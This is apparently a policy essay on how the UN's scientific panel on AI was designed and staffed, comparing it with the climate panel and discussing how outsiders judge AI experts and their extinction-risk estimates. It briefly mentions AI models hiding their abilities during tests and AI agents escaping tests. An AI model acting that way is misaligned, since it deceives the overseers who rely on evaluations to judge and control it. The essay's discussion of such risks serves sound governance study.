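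Nobody had shown that the figures were wrong. The governments removed them because they might matter in a negotiation, which is a poor reason to leave something out of a scientific summary. But grouping countries by income rather than by historical emissions was also a political choice, and the objectors were right that it would have helped one side. The research remained in the full report, and authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. Approval therefore didn't suppress the findings, but a minister who read only the summary would not have seen them.

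Additions can also do damage. In 2022, Saudi delegates repeatedly asked to add the word "unabated" to passages about cutting emissions, a change that would leave room for fossil fuels combined with carbon capture. That year's summary on limiting climate change grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval.

On balance, having governments approve a report seems worth the drawbacks when they are about to negotiate over its subject and need facts that none of them can later disown. It is harder to justify for AI, where no treaty talks depend on the UN AI Panel's report. Approval would be easier to justify if governments began to negotiate verification, but they would then also have more reason to remove findings. For example, the panel's preliminary report gives the American and Chinese shares of the world's largest computing clusters. Those figures would be among the first that delegates tried to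 delete if governments used them to decide which countries to inspect.

### What is different about AI

Speed is the most obvious difference. The climate panel called for authors in March 2025, and the first of their main reports is due in mid-2028, more than three years later. An AI assessment on that schedule would describe models that companies had already replaced several times.

The climate panel can't easily go faster, partly because its members disagree about whether it should. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service that covers environmental talks, reported that some states wanted the reports ready for a 2028 review of climate action, while others wanted more time for governments to comment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that the question was still open in March 2026, when some members with few resources had stayed away and others had no mandate to negotiate.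 India asked that month for at least 12 weeks between review periods. A ministry with two climate specialists needs that time, so a faster process would leave it out more often. An AI panel has to accept some of this unfairness or publish too late to be useful.

While governments were still negotiating the UN AI Panel, Julia Morse, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A committee of independent experts would write a yearly report, drawing on working-group reports published every six months. A council of 40 states would then review it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states if all 40 voted. At the climate panel, a few determined governments can get a passage deleted by withholding consent, but under this proposal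 they could only add a footnote.

The proposal's last step is weak because approving the whole report would also take a two-thirds vote. Fourteen states could therefore block a report they had failed to amend. It would be safer to let the experts publish anyway, with the footnotes attached. The General Assembly created no such council, so the UN AI Panel avoids this problem but lacks whatever political weight approval would have brought.

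A second difference is access to evidence. Climate authors work mainly from published research, and other scientists can usually check the measurements behind it. In AI, the companies hold much of the best evidence about what their models can do. The climate panel allows authors to use unpublished material if reviewers can see it, but a frontier laboratory is unlikely to show confidential test results to hundreds of reviewers in dozens of countries. Morse and colleagues propose regular meetings with an industry council and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. This would bring in information, but the companies would still decide what to reveal. An AI panel therefore needs a rule, mostly unnecessary for climate scientists, that authors must state for each important finding whether anyone outside the company has been able to check it.

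An AI panel also has less settled science to summarise than the climate panel does. Climate researchers have temperature records going back more than a century and a physical theory that explains them. AI researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities, and results for one model may not hold for the next. Some people conclude that an AI panel has little to assess.

An AI panel can be useful before the science is settled. Climate science also looked less certain in 1990, when the American delegation wanted the climate panel's first report to stress the uncertainty. Governments need to know what researchers agree on, which disputes are serious, and what evidence would settle them. The climate panel's authors grade their confidence by the strength of the evidence and the agreement among researchers, and they have to describe credible minority views. An AI panel can copy both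 practices immediately, but it should expect to use "low confidence" more often and to revise its findings within months.

### Who sets the rules of procedure

Governments wrote the climate panel's rules on nomination, review and approval. The UN AI Panel works differently, and Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, regards this as one of the most important differences between the two. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) compares the AI panel with the climate panel and with IPBES, the similar body for biodiversity.

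| | Climate panel | Biodiversity panel | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rules of procedure | All member states | All member states | Two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| Time per assessment | Six to seven years | Three years | One year, with shorter briefs in between |
| Governments approve the summary | Yes | Yes | No |

In the two older bodies, a full meeting of member states sets the rules for the experts' work, including how they prepare reports, make decisions and handle conflicts of interest, and an elected bureau administers them. At the UN AI Panel, up to five experts have to both set and administer the rules. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. Developing countries had asked for a modest channel for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries opposed any such link. Oweke had negotiated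 for the developing countries, so his account comes from one side of the dispute, though he accepts that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility.

The climate panel's record offers some support both for having governments set the rules and for letting experts set their own. After the press found errors in the fourth assessment, an independent review led governments to tighten the procedures for drafting, expressing uncertainty and correcting mistakes. Scientists who had written their own rules might have been slower to admit that the rules had failed. But governments can be very slow. They are supposed to review the panel's principles at least every five years. The pandemic disrupted the review due in 2020, and in March 2026 they were still arguing over whether to set up a group to work on the next one. Five experts could amend a rule in an afternoon, which is an advantage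 when the subject changes as fast as AI does.

The arrangement is risky because the same people write the rules and apply them. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting on AI diplomacy asked for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making. The five could address much of this concern by publishing their draft rules and putting them to a vote of all forty members. The rule on dissent matters most. When members disagree about how dangerous a model is, the co-chairs will often have their own views, so they shouldn't decide whether a minority opinion appears in the report. Any member should be able to add a signed footnote without the co-chairs' permission.

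## How the forty members of the UN AI Panel were chosen

The idea for the UN AI Panel came from the High-level Advisory Body. António Guterres picked the body's members himself, without asking the General Assembly to vote on them. His office invited nominations in August 2023, and he announced the members in October. They were a mixture of researchers, officials and company executives. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, were the co-chairs. The other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates.

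The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel that would report to every government. A Secretary-General can reasonably choose his own advisers, but governments wanted some say in who sat on this panel. When they agreed in September 2024 to create it, they put off deciding how to select its members.

### Five drafts

Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations in New York in 2025. Their first text, the zero draft of 19 March, divided the panel into two committees, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary for civil-society groups. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40. States would therefore have chosen two thirds of the members, but the experts would have run the panel by overseeing every publication, choosing the research topics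 and assigning the advisers to working groups.

Members of both committees would have served in a personal capacity, so it was unclear what the advisers were for. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the Expert Committee because it thought 20 people could keep up with the technology. The *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), from the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories, warned that the advisers might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. This worry was reasonable, because the forty advisers, elected by governments, would have outnumbered the experts two to one, and the draft set no limit on their contribution.

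The first revision, of 15 May, proposed a single panel of 40 members chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a committee of 20. The Secretary-General would appoint ten. Member states would nominate the other ten and elect them through a new Plenary on AI, where governments would also discuss the panel's work twice a year.

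Under this plan, neither the Secretary-General nor the Assembly would have chosen any expert directly. If the committee decided by majority, each half would have needed at least one vote from the other. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human-rights organisation, considered the committee an important improvement. But the process would have been slow, because states would have had to set up a plenary and hold an election before anyone could read an application. CADE's summary also includes no way to break a ten-to-ten tie.

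Governments discussed the appointment committee at three meetings in late May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The second revision of the draft resolution, dated 4 June, a week after the last meeting, dropped the committee. Under the revised text, published in full as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend "a closed list of forty members" for the Assembly to appoint. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* confirms that the revision also dropped the plenary.

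With a closed list, states could accept or reject the whole list but couldn't replace a name. This change moved more power to the Secretary-General than any other in the negotiations. States had been set to elect half of the selectors, but now they would have only one vote at the end, on a list that would be awkward to reject. Global Partners Digital called the new draft a "clear regression".

The reason was probably the dispute Oweke describes over government influence, in which developing countries also wanted a larger part in nominating the experts. The closed list gave richer countries most of what they wanted and suited anyone who wanted the panel to start soon.

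The later drafts limited how the Secretary-General could use his new power. In the third revision, of 24 June, negotiators barred UN employees from the panel, allowed no more than two members of any nationality and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists these changes. The second revision had only encouraged disclosure.

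The fourth revision, dated 17 July, allowed no more than two panel members of the same affiliation but dropped the same limit on nationality, so one country could have taken most of the seats. It also did not mention candidates nominated by governments. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restored both the nationality limit and the reference to government nominees. Member states adopted it without a vote on 26 August. It required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, which meant he had to look at them but could reject them all.

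| Text, 2025 | Who selects the experts | What states control |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20, Assembly elects 40 advisers | Two thirds of the members, but not the committee in charge |
| First revision, 15 May | Appointment committee of 20 | Half of the committee |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General | One vote on a closed list |
| Third revision, 24 June | Secretary-General | As before, with at most two members per nationality |
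| Fourth revision, 17 July | Secretary-General | One vote on a list, with at most two members per affiliation |
| Final text, 26 August | Secretary-General | One vote on a list, both limits, and consideration for their nominees |

The nationality limit restrained the largest states as much as it did the Secretary-General. Without it, he could have filled half the panel with Americans and defended each choice on scientific grounds. Because of the limit, small states could expect most seats to go to countries other than the United States and China, though they had no control over which ones.

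### An elected council of states

While the zero draft was still under discussion, Morse and colleagues at Oxford proposed keeping an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people but replacing the forty advisers with a council of forty states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. Each of the UN's five regions would have three or four reserved seats, leaving 20 to 25 for open election. By custom, the council would always include the leading AI countries.

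Under their proposal, the UN's digital office would sort the applications, the Secretary-General would propose a slate, and the council would approve it. States could have adopted this part of the plan without giving the council any power over the experts' reports. Forty governments can discuss a list of names in a way that 193 can't. They could ask why a candidate was included and have the Secretary-General reconsider before he made the list public.

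The proposal also made it clearer than the zero draft did who had a political role. Advisers elected by governments would have been pressed to act as delegates while claiming to speak only for themselves. A council of states would have openly represented governments, and the experts could have stayed separate from it.

Its weakness is again the two-thirds rule, which would let 14 states block a slate and leave the panel without members. A simple majority would be safer for appointments. Morse and colleagues also wanted to bar anyone with a current job in industry or government from the Expert Committee, which would have disqualified several of the people the UN eventually chose.

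The Oxford plan would have involved 75 to 100 people, including four working groups of 15 to 20 outside specialists each. The UN panel's forty members have to cover the whole subject themselves, although they can set up working groups and consult outsiders informally.

### From 2,600 applicants to one list

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office then reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres (AP). On 4 February 2026, he and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told journalists they were sending forty names to the General Assembly (UN News, 2026).

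The UN AI Panel had 40 places for 2,600 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 1.5%. The climate panel's latest rate was about 18%, but its candidates first needed a nomination. Anyone could apply to the UN AI Panel, so its pool probably included many people with little chance of being selected.

Applicants' chances also varied widely around the average. If an Indian computer scientist competed with 300 compatriots for at most two places, and a candidate from a small island state competed with one, the Indian applicant's chances would have been much lower. The UN's account doesn't break down the applications by country, sex or field, so outsiders can't calculate how much the balance requirements helped or hurt a given group.

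The reviewers had 96 days between the deadline and the announcement, so they averaged about 27 applications a day, including weekends and Christmas. They must have rejected most people after a short look at a CV. That is normal for a large competition, but it favours candidates with famous employers and long publication lists, because a tired reader notices those first.

The three bodies that reviewed the applicants also provide staff for the panel's secretariat. Governments had not wanted the digital office to control the secretariat. Oweke writes that they preferred to draw on the wider group of UN agencies working on AI, partly because those agencies compete for money and mandates. Gill and the digital office coordinate the secretariat anyway. The UN insists that these staff do not direct the scientific work and that no UN office reviews the findings. But an agency that helps select a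 panel could favour people who think well of its programmes, and a few outside scientists among the reviewers would have reduced suspicion of such favouritism.

### Who the forty are

The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show 37 nationalities among the forty members. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. This is a wide spread for so small a group, since the Secretary-General could have filled the panel from only 20 countries by choosing two members from each. Still, roughly a hundred of the countries with applicants have no member.

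The table shows how many members come from each of the UN's regional groups and how many each group would have if seats were proportional to its number of states.

| Regional group | Panel members | States in the group | Proportional seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 | 11 |
| Africa | 8 | 54 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 | 7 |
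| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 | 5 |

The Western group, which here includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye, has more than twice its proportional share of seats, and every other group has somewhat less than its share. The panel would look less balanced if seats were compared with population, since the Asia-Pacific group has more than half of the world's people but a quarter of the seats. It would probably look more balanced if seats were compared with published AI research, because most African countries produce very little. The selectors seem to have compromised between these measures, which is defensible.

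Counting nationalities overstates the panel's variety, as it does for the climate panel. Eight members hold or have held posts at American universities, but only two of the eight are American citizens. The others include Hoda Heidari, an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, who teaches in St Louis. Four of the eight African members have university posts in Europe or North America. Choosing scientists who work abroad is partly defensible, because a scientist in Iran or Burkina Faso might find it harder to get the computing power and travel permits that the work requires.

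The limit on affiliation seems to have affected who was chosen, since Princeton and ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, each have exactly two people on the panel.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men. Its share of women, 47.5%, is slightly higher than among the climate panel's current authors. The range of disciplines is much narrower. Based on a rough sorting of the biographies, 31 of the forty are mainly computer scientists or AI engineers. The other nine include two physicists, a physician, a philosopher, a journalist, an economist and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online.

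A panel that has to judge what AI models can do needs many computer scientists, and some of those chosen also study the social effects of their field. Aleksandra Korolova, for example, holds a joint post in computer science and public affairs at Princeton. But the panel's mandate also covers the impacts of AI, and its first report has a chapter on the economy. The panel has only one economist, which is few for a chapter that governments will read closely because jobs are among their voters' main worries. The resolution calls for "an interdisciplinary perspective" but sets no minimum for any discipline, and the selectors evidently gave disciplinary balance less weight than geography and sex, which outsiders can count more easily.

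### The vote on the slate

The General Assembly appointed all forty members on 12 February 2026, eight days after Guterres and Gill had announced the names to journalists. The vote was 117 to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states didn't vote. About 61% of the membership voted in favour, which is weaker support than the 117-to-two result suggests, though absences are common in the Assembly and shouldn't all be read as objections.

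The Assembly voted only because the United States asked it to. Earlier in the same meeting, it had appointed an American and a Mexican to a UN inspection unit without a vote.

One of the American government's two complaints was about the panel's mandate. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" and told the Assembly that her government would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The American delegation wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle a technology that will decide economic competition.

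The American complaint doesn't fit a panel that can't regulate anything. The United States let the resolution that created the panel pass without a vote in August 2025, when the panel's powers were the same. A better American argument is that a scientific report can lead to regulation later by giving governments a common account of the dangers. It can, and many of the panel's supporters hope it will. But the same argument would have applied to the UN's climate panel, and a government that expects the science to be wrong has more to gain from joining the discussion than from staying out.

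The other complaint, that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way", is harder to dismiss. The UN published its general criteria and the number of applicants. Its account does not show how reviewers chose between a candidate with a stronger scientific record and one from an unrepresented region, how many people reached the final round, or how many of the forty were nominated by governments. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the selectors did a favour for an important state. The UN had good reason to withhold the names of rejected applicants, but it could have published the scoring method and the size of the shortlist without embarrassing anyone.

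More openness would probably not have changed the American vote, since the United States objected to the panel's existence, but it might have helped with other governments later. Any state that dislikes a finding can now repeat the complaint, and the UN has little evidence to answer it.

Most of the governments that spoke defended the panel and said little about the selection, though Mexico praised the care that had gone into choosing the members. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote. Cyprus, which spoke for the European Union and a number of other states, asked the members to protect their independence. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with fewer engineers and computers, as a "core issue". The experts do not have to do so, but a request from one of the two leading AI powers is hard to overlook.

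Ukraine supported the panel and joined the statement that Cyprus read out, but it objected to the Russian member because of his ties to a state-owned bank. Because there was a single vote on all forty names, Ukraine could not oppose him alone, so it abstained on the whole slate.

Voting on each name separately would have solved Ukraine's problem but created several worse ones. Governments would have judged candidates by nationality, and the Russian, Israeli and Iranian members would each have faced a group of states with a reason to vote no, whatever they had published. Each defeat would also have upset the balance of regions and sexes that the resolution requires, so the Secretary-General would have had to redo the rest of the list. Voting on the whole list at once protects unpopular candidates, which seems more important for a scientific panel than the chance to remove one person.

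States could have had a fairer chance to object before the vote. The Secretary-General could have published a provisional list, allowed a month for written objections about a candidate's competence or interests, and replied to each one before settling the final list. He would still have made the decision, but Ukraine would have received an answer to its objection, and the Assembly would have known that answer when it voted.

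### Electing the co-chairs

The panel first met by video on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as its co-chairs. Under the resolution, one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The UN's account includes no vote count and no mention of other candidates.

Members who had mostly never worked together had to choose leaders at their first meeting. In such elections, people tend to vote for names they already know. The two most famous people on the list were Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist, and Ressa, a journalist with a Nobel Prize. Fame helps a panel get ministers' attention, but it is weaker evidence that someone can get forty busy people to agree on a text. It is also debatable whether a journalist should lead a scientific panel. The members might have done better to elect temporary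 chairs and hold the real vote after a few months.

Guterres told the panel's members at the meeting that they had only a few months to agree on working methods, form working groups and write a first assessment, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Bengio's experience chairing the International AI Safety Report was therefore a great advantage, but it also means that the same man leads both of the scientific assessments of AI that governments now have. If he is wrong about something important, the second report is less likely to correct the first.

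The panel can also elect up to three vice-chairs, but the UN's list of members doesn't show any. If there are none, the two co-chairs set the rules of procedure alone.

On the day the members were appointed, Britain's representative asked them to agree on how they would use evidence, write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. In July 2026, after the panel's first report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden still found no such account. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that readers don't know how the panel decides when its members disagree, or how large a majority it counts as a consensus. It is unclear whether the panel has adopted rules since then. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the panel.

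### Disagreement in the preliminary report

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting and five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. Its main warning, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

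According to its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The panel addresses disagreement among its own members only in a disclaimer, stating that the report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members also affirm there their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous".

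Disclaimers like this are common in reports by large groups, and they let people sign a text they mostly accept. But a reader can't tell whether one member rejected a finding or fifteen did. Even members who agree with a finding may differ widely, because the warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" gives no probability. A member who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can agree with it, and so can one who thinks it is one in three, though they would give a government very different advice.

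Tucker and colleagues rightly want the panel to set out competing views and state how strong the evidence is for each. The co-chairs could start by asking all forty members to rate each main finding in private, then publishing the spread of answers beside it. This would take an afternoon and require no negotiation over wording. Keeping individual answers private would help protect members from countries where contradicting the government is dangerous. For the same reason, the critics' proposal to publish records of the panel's deliberations needs some care, and summaries without names would be more sensible than transcripts.

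Their other main criticism is that the report concentrates on the most advanced models and on catastrophe and treats ordinary harms and inequality much more thinly, which they say reflects the interests of the panel's most prominent members. The contents of the report only partly support them. The chapters on human rights, information, culture and children take up about five pages together, compared with three for the chapter on security and the environment, and several of the report's eight headline findings are about inequality between countries. Page counts are a crude measure, since a short passage on catastrophe can attract more attention than a long one on language data, but the charge of neglect still looks exaggerated. The complaint about method holds up better, because the report doesn't explain how the members chose or ranked their topics. Since the selection of the members was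 also unexplained, the panel can't easily ask readers to trust it on this too.

Haste probably caused some of these faults. The forty members had just met, and they wrote a report on the whole of AI in four months while also inventing the procedures for writing it. The report is labelled "preliminary" in its title. The next annual report, which the panel is preparing for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, will be a better test because the panel will have had about ten more months.

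### The review in 2027

The General Assembly can reopen the arrangement in the session that begins in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the panel. Under the draft of 4 June 2025, the panel "shall be reviewed" then. The final wording is looser, stating that the continuation of the panel's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon".

If governments decide nothing, the natural reading is that the panel continues, because the resolution sets no end date and the members' terms run until 11 February 2029. This is not entirely clear, and an opponent could argue that the terms of reference need a positive decision to continue. That opponent would lose if states voted as they did in February 2026, when only two voted against the members.

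Losing funding is the more serious danger to the panel. The UN has to support it from existing resources, and voluntary donors, including Germany, Japan and Spain, provide the rest. A government that couldn't win a vote to abolish the panel could still press the donors to stop giving, or cut its own contribution to the UN budget that pays for the staff.

The timing also puts pressure on the experts. They will present their next report about four months before the session at which the governments that receive it may decide the panel's future. A frank chapter on a powerful state's AI industry would be riskier in May 2027 than a year later. It would have been better to hold the review at the end of the members' term, when they had published all their reports and had nothing left to protect.

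States could also use the review to fix the selection rule before the next selection. All forty terms end on the same day, and the resolution doesn't specify whether members can serve twice. If they can't, or if the next Secretary-General prefers new people, the panel will lose everyone who knows how it works, and forty newcomers will again elect their leaders at their first meeting. States could avoid this by replacing about a third of the members each year. The selectors would then fill only 13 or 14 places at a time, so they could spend longer on each applicant, and no single Secretary-General would choose the whole panel at once.

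## What makes someone a credible expert on AI

Most of the diplomats who voted on the UN AI Panel's forty members could not have judged the members' research, and ministers have the same problem when two eminent researchers contradict each other. Philosophers and sociologists have developed ways for outsiders to choose between experts, but most of these methods work less well for AI than for older sciences.

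### How a non-expert can judge an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to decide reasonably which of two rival experts to trust more.

1. Arguments. A novice usually can't check an expert's premises but can notice who answers objections. If a researcher claims that a model hid its abilities during a test, and a critic offers an innocent explanation, the novice can see whether the researcher addresses it or just repeats the claim.
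2. Agreement. A minister can ask how many other AI researchers share the fear that people will lose control of AI.
3. Appraisals by other experts, including degrees, posts and prizes. The Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, is one.
4. Interests and biases. An employee who owns shares in a laboratory has a reason to call its models safe.
5. Track record. If someone predicted in 2020 what language models would be able to do by 2023, anyone can now check the prediction.

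Goldman warns that a quick, smooth debater may just have had good coaching. He also uses Bayes's rule to show that counting experts can mislead. The rule multiplies the odds on a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a minister starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and a researcher says that it is. The researcher would say this 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If an equally reliable colleague tests the model separately and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the colleague would repeat the researcher's opinion whether or not it was right, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many such colleagues agree.

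Agreement among AI researchers who studied under the same few professors, or learned about catastrophe from the same few essays, is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of researchers who formed their views independently. The same is true when a laboratory's employees all think its safeguards work.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence, though novices can seldom get it. They can sometimes check a prediction they couldn't have made themselves, such as an astronomer's date for an eclipse. Famous AI researchers have mixed records, and have both overestimated and underestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still training them in 2021. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's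 chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. One wrong prediction from each man is not much help in deciding which of them to trust.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic. It argues that novices won't dependably reach a better-justified judgement by trying to pick the more reliable expert.

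Anderson (2011) is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge scientific testimony, and uses global warming as her example. Under her method, a reader first ranks people by expertise, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the field's leading researchers. The reader then checks whether they are honest, looking for conflicts of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents, and whether they act responsibly by submitting to peer review, sharing data and answering objections. Finally, the reader looks for a consensus among the experts who pass, and suspends judgement if there is none.

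Each of these steps is harder for AI. The ranking assumes that everyone knows which field a question belongs to. Whether AI will put clerks out of work is partly a question for labour economists, and a leader in deep learning would rank well below them on it. Anderson also trusts scientists less if they tell the press about their findings before their colleagues have seen them. Frontier laboratories often announce results on their own websites without peer review, so anyone applying this test strictly would have to distrust many of the people who know the newest models best. A government can't suspend judgement for long, because companies will keep releasing models while it waits.

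The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans suggested in 2002 that outsiders look at what experts can do. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to advance a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it intelligently with those who do. An engineer who has trained a large language model has contributory expertise. A lawyer who has spent years questioning such engineers may have interactional expertise, and could recognise an evasive answer without being able to train a model.

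A contributory expert doesn't need a degree. Collins and Evans give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and where the rainwater went, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. The closest equivalents in AI are probably the low-paid workers who label data and check models' answers, because they see thousands of mistakes that a model's designers never look at.

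Collins and Evans also separate knowledge from having a stake in a decision. If London financiers had bought the farms, they would have gained a right to be heard, but the farmers would still have been the experts on the sheep. An illustrator whose pictures a company used to train a model has a similar right, whether or not she knows how the model works. Collins and Evans argue that scientists outside their own specialism have no more technical authority than other citizens. By this standard, a physicist on the UN AI Panel would need to have worked on AI to speak about it as an expert.

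### What the usual credentials show

Selectors rarely have time to test what candidates can do, so they look at credentials. The resolution that established the UN AI Panel sets formal criteria, but selectors still have to decide what counts as evidence of expertise.

| Credential | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and prizes | Other researchers found the work useful | Knowledge of current models, or skill at predicting their effects |
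| Work on frontier models | Knowledge of how companies build and test them | Freedom to speak openly about an employer |
| Research on AI safety | Knowledge of how models can fail or deceive | That the danger is large |
| Knowledge of law or society | Understanding of how institutions and people respond to technology | Ability to tell whether a claimed capability is real |
| Experience of harm | How a particular failure happened and what it did to people | How common such failures are |
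| Public standing | Ability to get attention from ministers and the press | Accuracy |

Citation counts favour older work in large fields. A deep-learning paper from 2015 has had more than ten years to be cited, while the best paper on how AI agents escape from tests may be a few months old.

People who already fear AI are more likely to choose safety research as a career, which biases the field toward concern. AI research as a whole may be biased the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

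People harmed by automated systems have knowledge that is easy to undervalue. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of software that scored people for risk. A parent who spent years trying to appeal could tell a panel things about human oversight that the software's designers probably never knew. But the parent could not say how often similar systems fail elsewhere, so the panel would also need someone who had studied many cases.

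### Bengio and Ressa

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the UN AI Panel's co-chairs, have very different credentials. Bengio helped to develop the methods behind modern AI and has since turned to safety research. Britain also chose him to chair the International AI Safety Report. Ressa co-founded Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, and has not built AI models. She faced organised online abuse and criminal charges while Rappler reported on President Rodrigo Duterte's government, and she won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression.

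In Collins and Evans's terms, Ressa has contributory expertise on what automated feeds and online manipulation do to journalism, which is within the panel's mandate. She would have to rely on her colleagues if the panel had to decide whether a model was hiding its abilities, as would Bengio if the question was how newsrooms survive a disinformation campaign. Each is a credible expert on part of the report, but readers can't tell which part from the prizes they have won.

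Inventing a method qualifies someone to forecast only some of its effects. An inventor may have a good idea of what future systems will be able to do, but predicting how many people will lose their jobs also requires knowing what companies will buy, what courts will allow and how workers will adapt. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly for this reason. Software became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists do other work too, and hospitals are slow to hand over decisions they could be sued for.

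The inventors' views deserve more weight on whether people could lose control of AI, because that depends more on what the systems can do and less on how quickly hospitals adopt them, but the inventors disagree even on this question.

### Disagreement on risk and timing

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, so a minister can't use it to choose between them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) names Bengio and Hinton among the researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. LeCun puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. He has also argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so he disagrees with them about timing as well as danger.

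*The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* gives estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe that range from LeCun's 0% to almost 100% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Hinton at about 50%. The figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. But *NDTV's Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton sees a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade. Hinton's two figures may measure different things, since only the 10% has a time limit. He also said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, but he usually gave 10 to 20% to allow for the views of people who were less worried. A minister who counted that lower figure as an independent opinion would count some of those people's views twice.

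*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Around the same time, Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former AI laboratory employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so the interviews show that some insiders are frightened but not how many.

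The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Portfolio's Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek (2026)* describes the fourth round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

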